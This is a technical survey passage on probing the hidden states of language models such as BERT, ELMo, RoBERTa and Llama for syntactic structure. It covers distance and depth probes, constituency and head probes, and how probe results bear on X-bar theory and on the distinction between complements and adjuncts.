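| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same vectors, after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
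| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The score in the first row is high because about half of all links in the English trees join neighbouring words. The untrained recurrent layer is the strictest baseline because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer and lacks only the training. The 17-point lead of ELMo's first layer over this baseline is therefore a better measure of what ELMo learned than the layer's full score of 77.

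The probe needs only a small part of the hidden state. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of dimensions that B maps to and found no gain beyond 64 or 128, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024.

A link that the probe misses may still be present in the hidden states in another form. *A tale of a probe and a parser* compares the structural probe with a conventional parser with equally few parameters. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, though the probe did better on rank correlation. Hewitt and Manning had expected a more powerful method to do better, but they were testing the stricter hypothesis that the distance between any two words reflects the whole path between them.

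Researchers still use the probe in almost its original form. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained a 64-dimensional probe on each layer of 13 decoder-only models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also fits one 64-dimensional probe at each stage of a model's computation.

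### Why squared distances can fit any tree

Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason for squaring them.

In the UD tree of "the student of physics with long hair", the words "the", "physics" and "hair" are each one link from "student" and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, "student" would have to lie halfway between "the" and "physics", and also halfway between "the" and "hair". That would put "physics" and "hair" at the same point, although they should be two units apart.

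Squared distances avoid the problem. If "student" is at the origin and the other three words are each one unit along a different perpendicular axis, the squared distance between any two of those three is 1 + 1 = 2 by Pythagoras' theorem.

The same construction works for every tree:

1. Put the topmost word at the origin.
2. Put each other word one unit away from its head, in a new direction perpendicular to all the directions used so far.

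A path of m links then consists of m perpendicular steps of length one, so the squared distance between its ends is m. A tree of n words has n − 1 links and needs n − 1 dimensions, so the example phrase needs six. Layer and Rhodes (2016) prove in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* that an exact fit is impossible with fewer. A probe with 64 dimensions therefore has enough for any sentence of up to 65 words.

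If one B, trained on thousands of sentences, predicts the trees of sentences it was not trained on, that is evidence that the model arranges its hidden states in a similar way from sentence to sentence. A good fit to a single sentence is not evidence of this, because seven hidden states with 1,024 numbers each will almost always be linearly independent, and then for any tree, including a wrong one, some B maps the hidden states onto it.

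A model could produce such an arrangement without systematically assigning directions to links. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so placing each word a random unit step from its head would give approximately the right distances, as Coenen and colleagues point out.

### From links to heads

Distance is the same in both directions, so the distance probe cannot show which of two linked words is the head. The distances 1, 1 and 2 fit a tree in which "chase" heads both nouns, but they fit equally well if "cats" heads "chase" and "chase" heads "mice".

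Hewitt and Manning considered the probe's lack of direction partly an advantage, because it leaves open which word is the head where linguists disagree, as they do about prepositions, determiners and auxiliary verbs. But it is a serious limitation for a test of X-bar theory.

Their second probe, the depth probe, gives the direction of each link. It trains a separate linear map so that the squared length of a word's mapped vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², equals the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. The coordinates of "cats chase mice" already satisfy this, since "chase" has length 0 and the nouns have length 1. Adding (3,3) to all three points would change these lengths but leave every distance the same, so the distances alone don't determine depth. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the depth probe identified the topmost word in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the untrained recurrent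 layer.

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the two probes to obtain directed trees, in which links run from the shallower word to the deeper one. This works for dependency trees, where a head is always one step above its dependents, but it would not work for an X-bar tree, where every word is a leaf. In the full X-bar tree of "the student of physics with long hair", both the determiner "the" and the noun "student" are three edges below the top NP, so their depths do not show which is the head.

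Neither probe identifies the type of a link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the direction from one word's vector to the other's encodes the type. Its Polar Probe is a single linear map B with two training targets. The first is the structural probe's distance target. The second is that the difference vectors B(hᵢ − hⱼ) of linked words should be parallel for links of the same type and perpendicular for links of different types.

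In "cats chase mice", the step from "chase" to its subject is (1,0) and the step to its object is (0,1). In "mice chase cats", the nouns should change places, with "mice" at (1,0) and "cats" at (0,1). The distances are the same in both sentences, but the directions show who chases whom and which word is the head. After training, the researchers average the difference vectors for each type of link to get a standard direction from head to dependent. If the vector for a new link points the opposite way, the head is the word it points to.

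The two targets cannot both be met exactly. Exact distances require all the links in a sentence to be perpendicular to each other, but the second target gives links of the same type the same direction. "The student read the letter" has two determiner links. If they point the same way, the identical steps from each noun to its "the" cancel out, and the two instances of "the" end up at a squared distance of 2 instead of 4. The minimum spanning tree is still correct in this case, because every true link has length 1 and every other pair of words is farther apart.

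In practice the compromise barely reduces accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the Polar Probe on UD trees of English web text and found that its UUAS matched that of the structural probe. They also scored how well it separates link types, with 50% as chance and 100% as perfect separation. The Polar Probe scored 95%, the unmapped hidden states 80% and the structural probe 74%, so the structural probe's map discards some information about link type. A Polar Probe on an untrained model scored 50%.

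They also counted the links for which the probe found the right pair of words, direction and type. At layer 16, the best layer in all three models, it did so for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have about twenty times as many parameters as BERT-large, but they are decoder-only models, so their hidden states cannot draw on later words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, that the probe's accuracy, like the structural probe's, falls when linked words are far apart in the sentence or deep in the tree.

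Covington's procedure builds an X-bar tree from links, heads, relation types and word order. The Polar Probe comes close to providing the first three, and the sentence itself provides the word order. But UD gives the same label to the links from "student" to its complement "physics" and to its adjunct "hair", so training pushes both links toward the same direction. A Polar Probe trained on separate labels for complements and adjuncts could test whether the hidden states distinguish them.

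### The order in which parts of the tree emerge

A probe at a single layer shows a finished tree. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traces how the tree develops from layer to layer. It divides the links of a sentence into the macro-structure, which links the main verb to its direct dependents, and micro-structures, which are the links inside those dependents, such as the subject or object. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the link from "received" to "film" is part of the macro-structure, and the link from "film" to "the" is part of a micro-structure.

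The researchers used 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences with automatically produced dependency trees, 40,000 of them for training. For each layer, they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of the hidden states up to that layer and computed UUAS separately for each group of links. They calculated an "expected layer", the average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer improved the score. If a score rises from 40 to 70 at layer 1 and to 80 at layer 2, the expected layer is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 1.25.

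In BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types. Links inside phrases emerged first, and links between the verb and those phrases emerged later. In the small and medium versions of GPT-2, a decoder-only model, both kinds of link emerged at about the same layers, so the bottom-up order is not a general property of transformers.

The study also relates this timing to behaviour, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the verb has to agree with "senators", not the nearer noun. BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. The macro-structure tended to emerge too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large did. *Derivational Probing* interprets this as a sign of an optimal time for connecting subject and verb, but the pattern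 comes from only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and its direction differs between the two models.

Building small phrases before the clause is compatible with X-bar theory and with any other theory that has phrases. X-bar theory claims more specifically that the object, as the verb's complement, joins the verb before the subject does. The study cannot test this claim because its macro-structure score combines the subject link and the object link.

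### What word distances could reveal about an X-bar tree

Exact distances between the leaves of a tree determine the whole tree, provided that every inner node branches. This is the tree-metric theorem, which Pachter and Speyer take as their starting point in *Reconstructing Trees from Subtree Weights*. The leaves of a constituency tree are words, so *Derivational Probing* is mathematically too pessimistic when it notes that its method may not extend to constituency trees because distances between words do not capture nodes that are not words. Biologists face the same problem when they reconstruct evolutionary trees, since they can compare living species, the leaves, but cannot observe the ancestors at the inner nodes.

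Take "the student of physics" with its full X-bar tree, and count the edges from each bare head to the others:

| | student | of | physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| student | | 4 | 6 |
| of | | | 4 |

Four words can be divided into two pairs in three ways. For each division, add the distances within the two pairs:

```
the–student  +  of–physics       =  5 + 4  =   9
the–of       +  student–physics  =  7 + 6  =  13
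the–physics  +  student–of       =  9 + 4  =  13
```

The theorem says that distances come from a tree exactly when, for every four leaves, the two largest sums are equal. The smallest sum shows which words are on the same side of the tree, here "the" and "student" on one side and "of" and "physics" on the other. Half the gap between 13 and 9 is the length of the path between the two sides. The result is this tree:

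```
the ───4─── N' ───2─── P' ───3─── physics
            │          │
            1          1
            │          │
         student       of
```

The distances reveal two inner nodes but not their labels. These nodes are the N' that joins "student" to its complement and the P' inside "of physics". The PP node between them does not branch, so it appears only as an edge of length 2 instead of 1.

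The NP at the top has disappeared too, because it has just two branches. *Tracing evolutionary links between species* (Steel, 2014) explains that most methods for building trees from data leave the position of the root open for this reason. The distances alone therefore fit [the [student [of physics]]] and [[the student] [of physics]] equally well. The ambiguity disappears when the phrase is part of a sentence. In "She met the student of physics", the NP has a third branch, leading up to the verb, and the distances show "student of physics" as a unit. Only the top of the whole sentence remains undetermined.

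The extra nodes do not require extra dimensions either. Layer and Rhodes show that the number of dimensions the leaves need depends only on how many leaves there are, so four words take up three dimensions however many nodes are above them.

The usual way of reading out the tree, a minimum spanning tree, would hide all this because its only nodes are the words. For the distances above, it links "the" to "student", "student" to "of" and "of" to "physics", which is the SUD tree of the phrase. *On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces* (2015) shows that a minimum spanning tree recovers the original tree when every node is one of the given points, as in a dependency tree. An X-bar tree would need a method that adds nodes, such as neighbour joining, which biologists use and which repeatedly replaces two leaves with a new node above them.

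Non-branching levels would be much harder to establish. In "student from Paris", the N' that contains only "student" puts "from" five edges from the noun, compared with four for "of" in "student of physics". A probe could detect this difference only as a slightly longer distance between the two words. When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to BERT-large, the average squared length of a dependency link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of relation, although the target was 1 for every type. With that much variation, one extra unit of length would be weak evidence for a non-branching N'.

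No one appears to have published a probe trained on X-bar path lengths. The closest is a distance probe in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021), which uses path lengths in ordinary constituency trees. Chen and Chin avoid the need for a new treebank by training the probe on UD distances. They then apply it to sentences in which the UD distance between two words stays constant while a generative analysis of the clause changes. If the distance the probe predicts also changes, the UD distance cannot be the reason.

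## Do the hidden states mark phrases, their categories and their heads?

Dependency probes recover links between words, but many phrases do not form a group in a dependency tree. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of tree using the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with constituency trees. Only 54% of the word groups in the constituency trees are also groups in the matching dependency trees, while 97% of the dependency groups appear in the constituency trees. Arps and colleagues therefore trained their probes on the constituency trees.

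### Predicting phrases and categories

In the first task, a linear classifier receives the hidden states of two words and predicts the category of the smallest phrase that contains both, their lowest common ancestor in the tree. It chooses among 28 categories. In the treebank sentence "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars in the U.S.", the answer is NP for "luxury" and "maker" and VP for "sold" and "cars".

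In the second task, chunking, the classifier takes one word at a time and predicts whether it begins, continues or ends the smallest phrase it belongs to, or is a phrase by itself. In a harder version, the classifier also predicts the category of that phrase.

The third task rebuilds whole trees from pairs of neighbouring words. One classifier predicts the category of each pair's lowest common ancestor, and another predicts how many levels this ancestor lies above or below the previous pair's. In the example, "sold" and "1,214" meet at the VP, "1,214" and "cars" meet at an NP one level down, and "cars" and "in" meet one level up, back at the VP. A third classifier handles single-word phrases, and the predictions of all three classifiers determine the tree.

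The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the probe finds.

| Task | RoBERTa | BERT with random layers | Random labels | RoBERTa, two thirds of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest common ancestor | 82.8 | 59.4 | 24.5 | 77.4 |
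| Chunking, position only | 96.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 93.3 |
| Chunking, position and category | 91.2 | 58.9 | 81.8 | 87.1 |
| Whole tree | 82.6 | 51.4 | – | 72.8 |

The second column comes from a network that keeps BERT's word vectors but has random weights in every layer. Training the layers raised scores by 22 to 32 points over this baseline. For the third column, the researchers gave every word, or every pair of words, a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising vocabulary. The chunking probe reached 82% this way, so its high scores on the real labels are weaker evidence than they seem. The ancestor probe reached only 24.5% on random labels, so memorisation cannot explain its 82.8% on the real ones.

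A probe might also rely on meaning, since "cars" is a likely thing to sell. To test this, Arps and colleagues replaced words with others found with the same part of speech, dependency relation to the head and kinds of dependents. The procedure replaced individual words, although the paper's abstract describes it as replacing constituents with each other. "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group". With two thirds of the words replaced in both training and test sentences, the F1 for whole trees fell by about ten points. The random network also lost almost seven points, so RoBERTa's lead shrank only from 31 points to 28. Most of the advantage from training therefore doesn't depend on sentences making sense, although this test is milder than one with invented words because the replacements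 are real words.

The probe recovers some categories more accurately than others. In a preprint of the study, Arps and colleagues list its confusions among the seven most frequent phrase categories. From their counts, the probe correctly labelled 87% of word pairs for prepositional phrases, but only 60% for adjective phrases. Adjective phrases are much rarer in the data, so this difference is not good evidence that the model represents them as a different kind of phrase.

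The four models also yield different trees. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa all score between 80 and 83 against the treebank, but the trees from RoBERTa and XLNet match each other with an F1 of only 81.8. The trees from two separately trained probes on RoBERTa match with an F1 of 96.3, so most of the disagreement comes from the models and not from random variation in probe training.

### Other languages and other models

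In *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023) also turned trees into labels on words. They tested multilingual models on constituency treebanks in ten languages and dependency treebanks in thirteen. They tested each model once with its trained weights frozen and once with random weights.

| Model | Constituency F1, trained | Constituency F1, random weights |
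|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 60.1 | 28.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 49.6 | 27.8 |
| CANINE-S | 33.7 | 27.2 |
| CANINE-C | 25.4 | 27.0 |

Multilingual BERT beat a version of itself with random weights in all ten languages. Of the two CANINE models, which read text character by character, the one trained to predict characters did slightly worse than random weights. In English, multilingual BERT reached 57.3, well below the 80.4 that Arps and colleagues report for the English version of BERT. The two studies used different probes as well as different models. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues gave their classifier one word's vector at a time, although the correct label also depends on the next word.

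Their study found no clear evidence that the models encode either constituency or dependency trees better. Most of the languages differ between the constituency and dependency sets, but Basque and Chinese are in both. The published scores for multilingual BERT imply that training removes 36% of the random version's errors on Basque constituency trees and 34% on Basque dependency trees. For Chinese the figures are 48% and 35%. The treebanks and the scoring differ between the two sets, so only a large gap would be good evidence that the model encodes one kind of tree better.

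Phrases are easier to recover from the hidden states with a trained classifier than from the attention weights of any one head. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) extracted trees from individual attention heads without training a probe. Even the best heads in BERT and RoBERTa produced trees only slightly better than those from a rule that always branches to the right, as in [the [luxury [auto maker]]].

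All the models in these studies can use the words on both sides of a position, so the scores do not apply to decoder-only models. Chen and Chin's 2026 work on decoder-only models used dependency distances, which do not test for phrase categories. A constituency probe on such a model would also need a different baseline. In the example, "cars" ends a noun phrase, but a decoder-only model computes its hidden state at "cars" before it processes "in", when the phrase could still continue with "and trucks". A probe for phrase endings would therefore partly measure how predictable the next word is. Adding the vector at "in" helps, but whether the prepositional phrase attaches to the verb or the noun may still depend on the words after "in".

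### Why treebank trees leave bar levels untested

The Penn Treebank has no X' nodes. In its tree for the example, the object and the phrase of place hang side by side from the VP, while X-bar theory puts the object lower:

```
Penn Treebank              X-bar
VP                         VP
├── sold                   └── V'
├── NP: 1,214 cars             ├── V'
└── PP: in the U.S.            │   ├── V: sold
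                               │   └── NP: 1,214 cars
                               └── PP: in the U.S.
```

In the treebank's tree, "sold" and "1,214" meet at the same node as "cars" and "in". In the X-bar tree, "cars" and "in" meet one level higher. A probe trained on the treebank learns to predict the treebank's structure, so a perfect score would not show whether the hidden states could also support the X-bar structure.

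The treebank's noun phrases fit X-bar theory even less well. Its annotators normally grouped the determiner with the noun first and put a following prepositional phrase outside that group, as in [[the acquisition] [of the publisher]]. This leaves out the unit "acquisition of the publisher", which X-bar theory requires. A probe that matches the treebank exactly on these phrases has therefore recovered a grouping that X-bar theory rejects.

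The replacement test shows how little the difference between complements and adjuncts matters to these scores. "Of Elsevier N.V." is plausibly a complement of "chairman", because it names what the person chairs, while "without Elsevier Hills" can only be an adjunct of "growth". The treebank gives both the same tree, so the correct answer for the probe is also the same.

A researcher could insert many of the missing nodes automatically, because the treebank tags some phrases by function, such as LOC for place and TMP for time. Phrases with these tags would attach to a higher V' and untagged objects to a lower one. Arps and colleagues removed the tags for the ancestor task to keep the number of categories small.

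### Function heads and content heads

Finding phrases doesn't settle which word heads each one, and linguists disagree about this whenever a function word is involved. They test for heads by asking, for example, which word carries the phrase's inflection, which one determines what else must be present, and which one can replace the whole phrase. In "ate the apple", the head is "ate" by all of these tests. In "will leave", "will" carries the tense and requires a bare verb after it, but "leave" contributes most of the meaning and selects the subject. Arnold Zwicky compared such tests in the 1980s and showed that they often give different results. A function head is the grammatical word, such as "will", and a content head is the word with the lexical meaning, such as "leave".

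In *Against strict headedness in syntax*, Lichte finds the definitions of a head and the tests for it surprisingly sloppy, although nearly all mainstream grammar formalisms treat headedness as an axiom. He offers an analysis without heads. If he is right, failing to mark one head per phrase may not be a flaw in a model.

In 1987, Steven Abney argued that "the company" is a determiner phrase, with "the" as its head and the noun phrase "company" as its complement. This gives nominals the same structure as clauses, where the function word "will" is the head and the verb phrase is its complement. It also removes the empty levels that Jackendoff gave "the". But the analysis needs a silent determiner for "students" in "students complained". Verbs also seem to select nouns rather than determiners. For example, "gather" requires a plural or collective subject, whichever determiner comes with it.

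UD and its variant SUD differ along these lines, but only for some words. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) explains that SUD puts auxiliaries above their verbs, prepositions above their complements and complementisers above their clauses. This list omits determiners, so comparing UD with SUD does not test the determiner phrase.

### Which heads fit the hidden states?

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* reports results from structural probes trained on UD and SUD trees in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language. The score is the share of words that the probe attaches to the right head. UD trees were easier to recover in most languages. For BERT, their average advantage was 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe could combine all layers. In Italian and Japanese, it exceeded 10 points. The results for Basque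 and Turkish, and to a lesser extent Finnish, leaned towards SUD, mostly in the first and last layers.

SUD often puts a function word between two content words, which makes its trees taller than UD's, with an average height of 5.9 links compared with 4.2. UD's advantage tends to be larger in languages where this difference in height is larger, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 13 languages. The advantage is among the largest in Japanese, whose trees grow from 4.4 links in UD to 8.2 in SUD. Turkish trees grow only from 3.0 to 3.4.

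So the result may have little to do with which word is the head. A probe that does worse on tall trees would favour UD even if the hidden states marked prepositions as heads. Parsers that could adjust BERT's weights learned the two schemes about equally well, attaching 89.9% of words correctly in UD and 89.6% in SUD. SUD is harder when the weights stay frozen and a linear map has to recover the trees. X-bar trees are taller than SUD trees, so a probe of this kind would probably fit them worse, and a low score would not be evidence against X-bar structure.

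The results by part of speech favour UD, and height explains this less easily. In "ran to the store", the phrase "to the store" modifies "ran". To capture this, the probe must link "ran" to "to" in SUD and to "store" in UD. The probe's accuracy for prepositions drops in SUD, but its accuracy for nouns does not drop correspondingly in UD. This could mean that the noun's hidden state encodes more about where the phrase attaches than the preposition's does.

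Trees induced from attention weights match SUD better than UD, which conflicts with the earlier result. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) induces them without training on a treebank, by checking which links remain when other words of the same kind replace the originals. For English, the trees matched 59.0% of SUD links and 46.4% of UD links. The method found only 2.3% of the UD links between a verb and the noun of a prepositional phrase, but 79.3% of the SUD links in the class that includes a verb's links to prepositions. The study does not explain the conflict. One difference is that a structural probe is trained to fit the distance between every two words, so tree height affects its training, while this method uses no target tree.

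Function heads also emerge when a grammar learns from raw text. Yang, Zhao and Tu (2021), in *Neural Bi-Lexicalized PCFG Induction*, trained a grammar on newspaper sentences without trees. It is a probabilistic context-free grammar whose probabilities come from neural networks, not a transformer language model. Each phrase carries a head word, and each rule passes on the head word of one of its two parts:

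```
A[ate]  →  B[ate]  C[apple]
```

The grammar assumes one head per phrase, as X-bar theory does, and learns only which part of the phrase supplies that head. It tended to make words such as "of" and "for" the heads of prepositional phrases, and "which" and "that" the heads of subordinate clauses. Its phrases reached an F1 of 60.4, higher than the other grammars in the comparison. But only 39.1% of its word-to-head links were correct by a standard that treats content words as heads. A variant with different statistical assumptions raised this to 45.7%, but its F1 for phrases fell to 47.7. Yang and colleagues suggest that forcing the grammar to use content words as heads would make it worse at finding phrases.

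Word order is a simpler explanation. The grammar generally put heads on the left, and English prepositions and complementisers come first in their phrases. Testing Japanese, where the corresponding words come last, would show whether the grammar tends to choose function words as heads or whatever is on the left.

In an older experiment, *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on Penn Treebank trees, which gave it the phrases. Whenever a phrase was complete, the network computed a vector for it from its category and a weighted average of its parts. The network learned the weights without being told which part should receive the most.

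| Phrase | Weights of the parts |
|---|---|
| the + final + hour | 0.00, 0.18, **0.81** |
| of + noun phrase | **0.97**, 0.03 |
| to + verb phrase | **0.99**, 0.01 |
| handle + noun phrase | 0.09, **0.91** |

The weights in most phrases concentrate on one part, as headedness predicts. That part is the function word in prepositional phrases and infinitives, and the noun in noun phrases. Determiners get almost no weight, the opposite of what the determiner phrase analysis would suggest. In simple verb phrases, the most heavily weighted part is usually the object, which is not the head in any standard theory. The weights thus show which part contributes most to the phrase's vector, which need not be the syntactic head.

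All versions of X-bar theory make the preposition the head of a prepositional phrase. UD's advantage in the 13 languages would therefore be evidence against all of them if it came from UD's choice of heads and not from tree height. The only evidence on whether the determiner heads its phrase comes from the weights in this recurrent network, and it supports the older analysis, in which the noun is the head.

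### How researchers assign heads to phrases

Training a probe to find heads requires labeled heads, which most constituency treebanks lack. The traditional solution is to identify them with a table of rules like the one Michael Collins developed for parsing in the 1990s. For each phrase category, the table specifies which parts to look for, in what order and from which side. For example, the rule for verb phrases might be to search from the left and take the first verb.

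Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Constituent Headedness*, derive heads from a dependency tree of the same sentence instead. The head of a phrase is the one word in it that depends on a word outside it. The definition also works for intermediate units, so researchers could apply it to an X-bar tree:

| Unit | Head from UD links | Head from SUD links |
|---|---|---|
| of physics | physics | of |
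| with long hair | hair | with |
| student of physics | student | student |
| the student of physics with long hair | student | student |

Qi and colleagues trained a classifier to reproduce such heads from the categories of a phrase and its parts, without any words. It chose the right part in 98.5% of English phrases and all the Chinese ones, while Collins-style rules reached 67.9% and 92.4%. The reference heads follow the conventions of one dependency scheme, so these scores don't show that the rules are linguistically wrong.

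These conventions can make a good classifier fail. In the English data, the head of a prepositional phrase is nearly always the last part, the noun phrase, while in the French and Chinese treebanks it is nearly always the preposition. Because of this difference, a classifier trained on English found the right head in only 0.09% of French prepositional phrases, while one trained on Chinese did so in 89.8%. A probe trained on these English heads would similarly learn to choose nouns, regardless of how the language model represents heads.

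If categories alone are enough to find 98.5% of heads in English, a probe can find heads from hidden states that encode categories but do not mark heads. To show that a model marks heads, a probe would have to do better than a classifier given only the categories, or succeed on phrases whose categories do not determine the head.

Success with phrases does not settle the matter either. Qi and colleagues trained the same parser with rule-based heads and with learned heads, which it used to split large phrases into pairs. The F1 for English phrases was 96.2 with one set of heads and 96.3 with the other.

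### Does the head's vector give the category of the phrase?

Projection implies that the category of a phrase should be predictable from its head. A baseline in the study by Arps and colleagues comes close to testing this. They repeated the ancestor task with the hidden state of only one of the two words. Accuracy was 66.5% with the left word and 40.8% with the right, compared with 82.8% with both. But they did not select the words for being heads. The left word does better because English trees mostly branch to the right, so it is usually closer to the shared node. The left word is the head in "sold 1,214 cars" but a modifier in "luxury auto maker". Sorting the pairs by which word is the head would separate the effect of headedness from that of position.

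Even then, a probe could easily get a high score. Nouns head noun phrases and prepositions head prepositional phrases, so a probe that reads only the head's part of speech would label most phrases correctly. It would score the same whether the model passes the category up to the phrase or only stores it with the word. A low score would be more informative, because the model cannot pass up a category that the head's vector lacks.

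A harder test would use words whose category depends on context, such as "reading", which heads a verb phrase in "reading the letter" and a noun phrase in "the careful reading of the letter". The probe could also try to predict the category of a whole phrase from words other than its head. If it predicts the category of "student of physics with long hair" less reliably from "hair" than from "student", the category is concentrated at the head. If it does just as well from "hair", the model has copied the category to the end of the phrase or spread it more widely.

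Clauses raise a different problem. If heads are taken from UD, "sold" is the head of both the VP and the whole sentence, so the probe would have to predict two labels from one vector. X-bar theory avoids this by giving the clause its own tense head, which is silent in this sentence. A hidden state could therefore match the theory's prediction and still fail a test based on UD heads.

The recurrent network of Kuncoro and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that a phrase's category can come from what is inside it. They trained a second version on trees that had brackets but no category labels. It recovered the brackets of new sentences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for the version trained with labels. In a plot of its phrase vectors, noun phrases, verb phrases and prepositional phrases formed largely separate clusters. Prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses overlapped,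 and phrases that began with words such as "for" or "under" grouped together regardless of their official category. Clauses with and without "that" lay close together.

The grouping by first word fits projection from a function head, but the small effect of "that" does not fit the idea that a complementiser determines the category of its clause. The network also had advantages over a transformer language model, because it received the correct brackets in training and computed a separate vector for every phrase. A transformer would have to find the phrases itself and keep their categories in the vectors of individual words.

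## Do models distinguish complements, adjuncts and specifiers?

A model can mark the head of every phrase and still treat everything attached to the head alike, as a UD tree does with "of physics" and "with long hair". To test whether a model distinguishes complements, adjuncts and specifiers, researchers need phrases that linguists classify the same way, but linguists disagree about many phrases.

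### Tests that disagree

Linguists mainly use five tests to tell complements from adjuncts:

| Test | Complement | Adjunct |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Sometimes impossible: "She put the book on the shelf", not "She put the book" | Possible: "She read the book (on the train)" |
| Order | Next to the head: "student of physics with long hair" | Outside the complement |
| Iteration | No second one of the same kind: not "She opened the window the door" | Any number: "They met on Monday in the park in the rain" |
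| "Do so" | Cannot follow it: not "Ana ate an apple and Ben did so a pear" | Can follow it: "Ana ate in the kitchen and Ben did so in the garden" |
| "One" | Cannot follow it: not "the one of physics" | Can follow it: "the one with long hair" |

A phrase that can't be omitted is probably a complement, but a phrase that can be omitted may be one too. "An apple" is a complement in "Ana ate an apple", even though "Ana ate" is also a good sentence. Some phrases that are needed also resemble adjuncts. In "She treated him badly", dropping "badly" changes the meaning of the verb, although "badly" describes manner, as adjuncts typically do.

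Tests for complements and adjuncts can conflict on instrument phrases. "Ana opened the crate with a crowbar and Ben did so with a hammer" is fine, so "with a crowbar" should be an adjunct. But "Ana opened the crate with a crowbar with a hammer" is odd, which suggests that it is a complement. The oddness may instead come from meaning, since opening a crate usually involves one main tool. Word order depends partly on length, because English speakers move long complements to the end, as in "She read on the train every letter that her father had sent her". The corpus search by Payne and colleagues cast doubt on the judgement behind the test with "one".

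In *Predicting the Argumenthood of English Prepositional Phrases*, Kim, Rawlins and colleagues (2019) conclude that no test or set of tests gives a necessary or sufficient criterion for being an argument, a phrase that a verb selects. They treat being an argument as a matter of degree.

### Labels from a treebank

The Penn Treebank does not mark complements, so researchers who want these labels have to derive them by rule. *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing* (Collins, 1997) gives a widely known set of rules. In its example, "Last week Marks bought Brooks", the treebank's tree has both "Last week" and "Marks" as noun phrases directly under the clause, so the shape of the tree does not show that only "Marks" is the subject.

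Collins marks a phrase as a complement if it passes two checks:

1. It has the right category in the right place. It must be a noun phrase or clause directly under a clause, a noun phrase, clause or verb phrase directly under a verb phrase, or the clause inside a subordinate clause.
2. It has none of ten function tags, among them those for time, place, manner and purpose.

He also marks whatever follows the preposition in a prepositional phrase. "Marks" and "Brooks" pass both checks, but "last week" fails the second because it has the tag for time.

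These labels differ from X-bar theory in three ways that matter for a probe. The rules never mark a prepositional phrase as a complement, so "on the shelf" in "put the book on the shelf" goes unmarked although the verb requires it. They also mark nothing directly inside a noun phrase, so the complement "of physics" and the adjunct "with long hair" are both unmarked. And they give the subject and the object the same mark, although the subject is a specifier and the object is a complement. A probe trained on these labels could score well by recognising noun phrases and clauses, except those that name a time or place.

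### What the verb and the preposition give away

Kim and colleagues took their labels from VerbNet, a dictionary that lists the sentence patterns of English verbs. They counted a verb-preposition pair as an argument if VerbNet lists the preposition for that verb, and as an adjunct otherwise. Combining 2,714 verbs with 60 prepositions gave 162,840 pairs, of which 13,544 were arguments. They drew an equal number of adjunct pairs at random, so guessing would be right half the time. They then trained a small neural network to classify each pair from the vectors of its two words.

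With vectors from ELMo, the network classified 95.5% of new pairs correctly. With word2vec, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, it still reached 94.0%. The high scores therefore come mostly from information about which prepositions go with which verbs, which a model can encode without representing the structure of any sentence. Some of the adjunct pairs are also combinations that nobody uses, so the network may partly have learned to separate possible pairs from impossible ones.

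Each pair of verb and preposition has a single label, regardless of the rest of the phrase. The pair "wait, for" therefore has the same label in "waited for a bus", where "for a bus" is a complement, and in "waited for a week", where "for a week" is an adjunct. In a later version, the network received whole sentences, and a third label marked pairs that did not occur in them. Accuracy rose to 97.4%, but pairs that did occur kept their old labels whatever noun followed.

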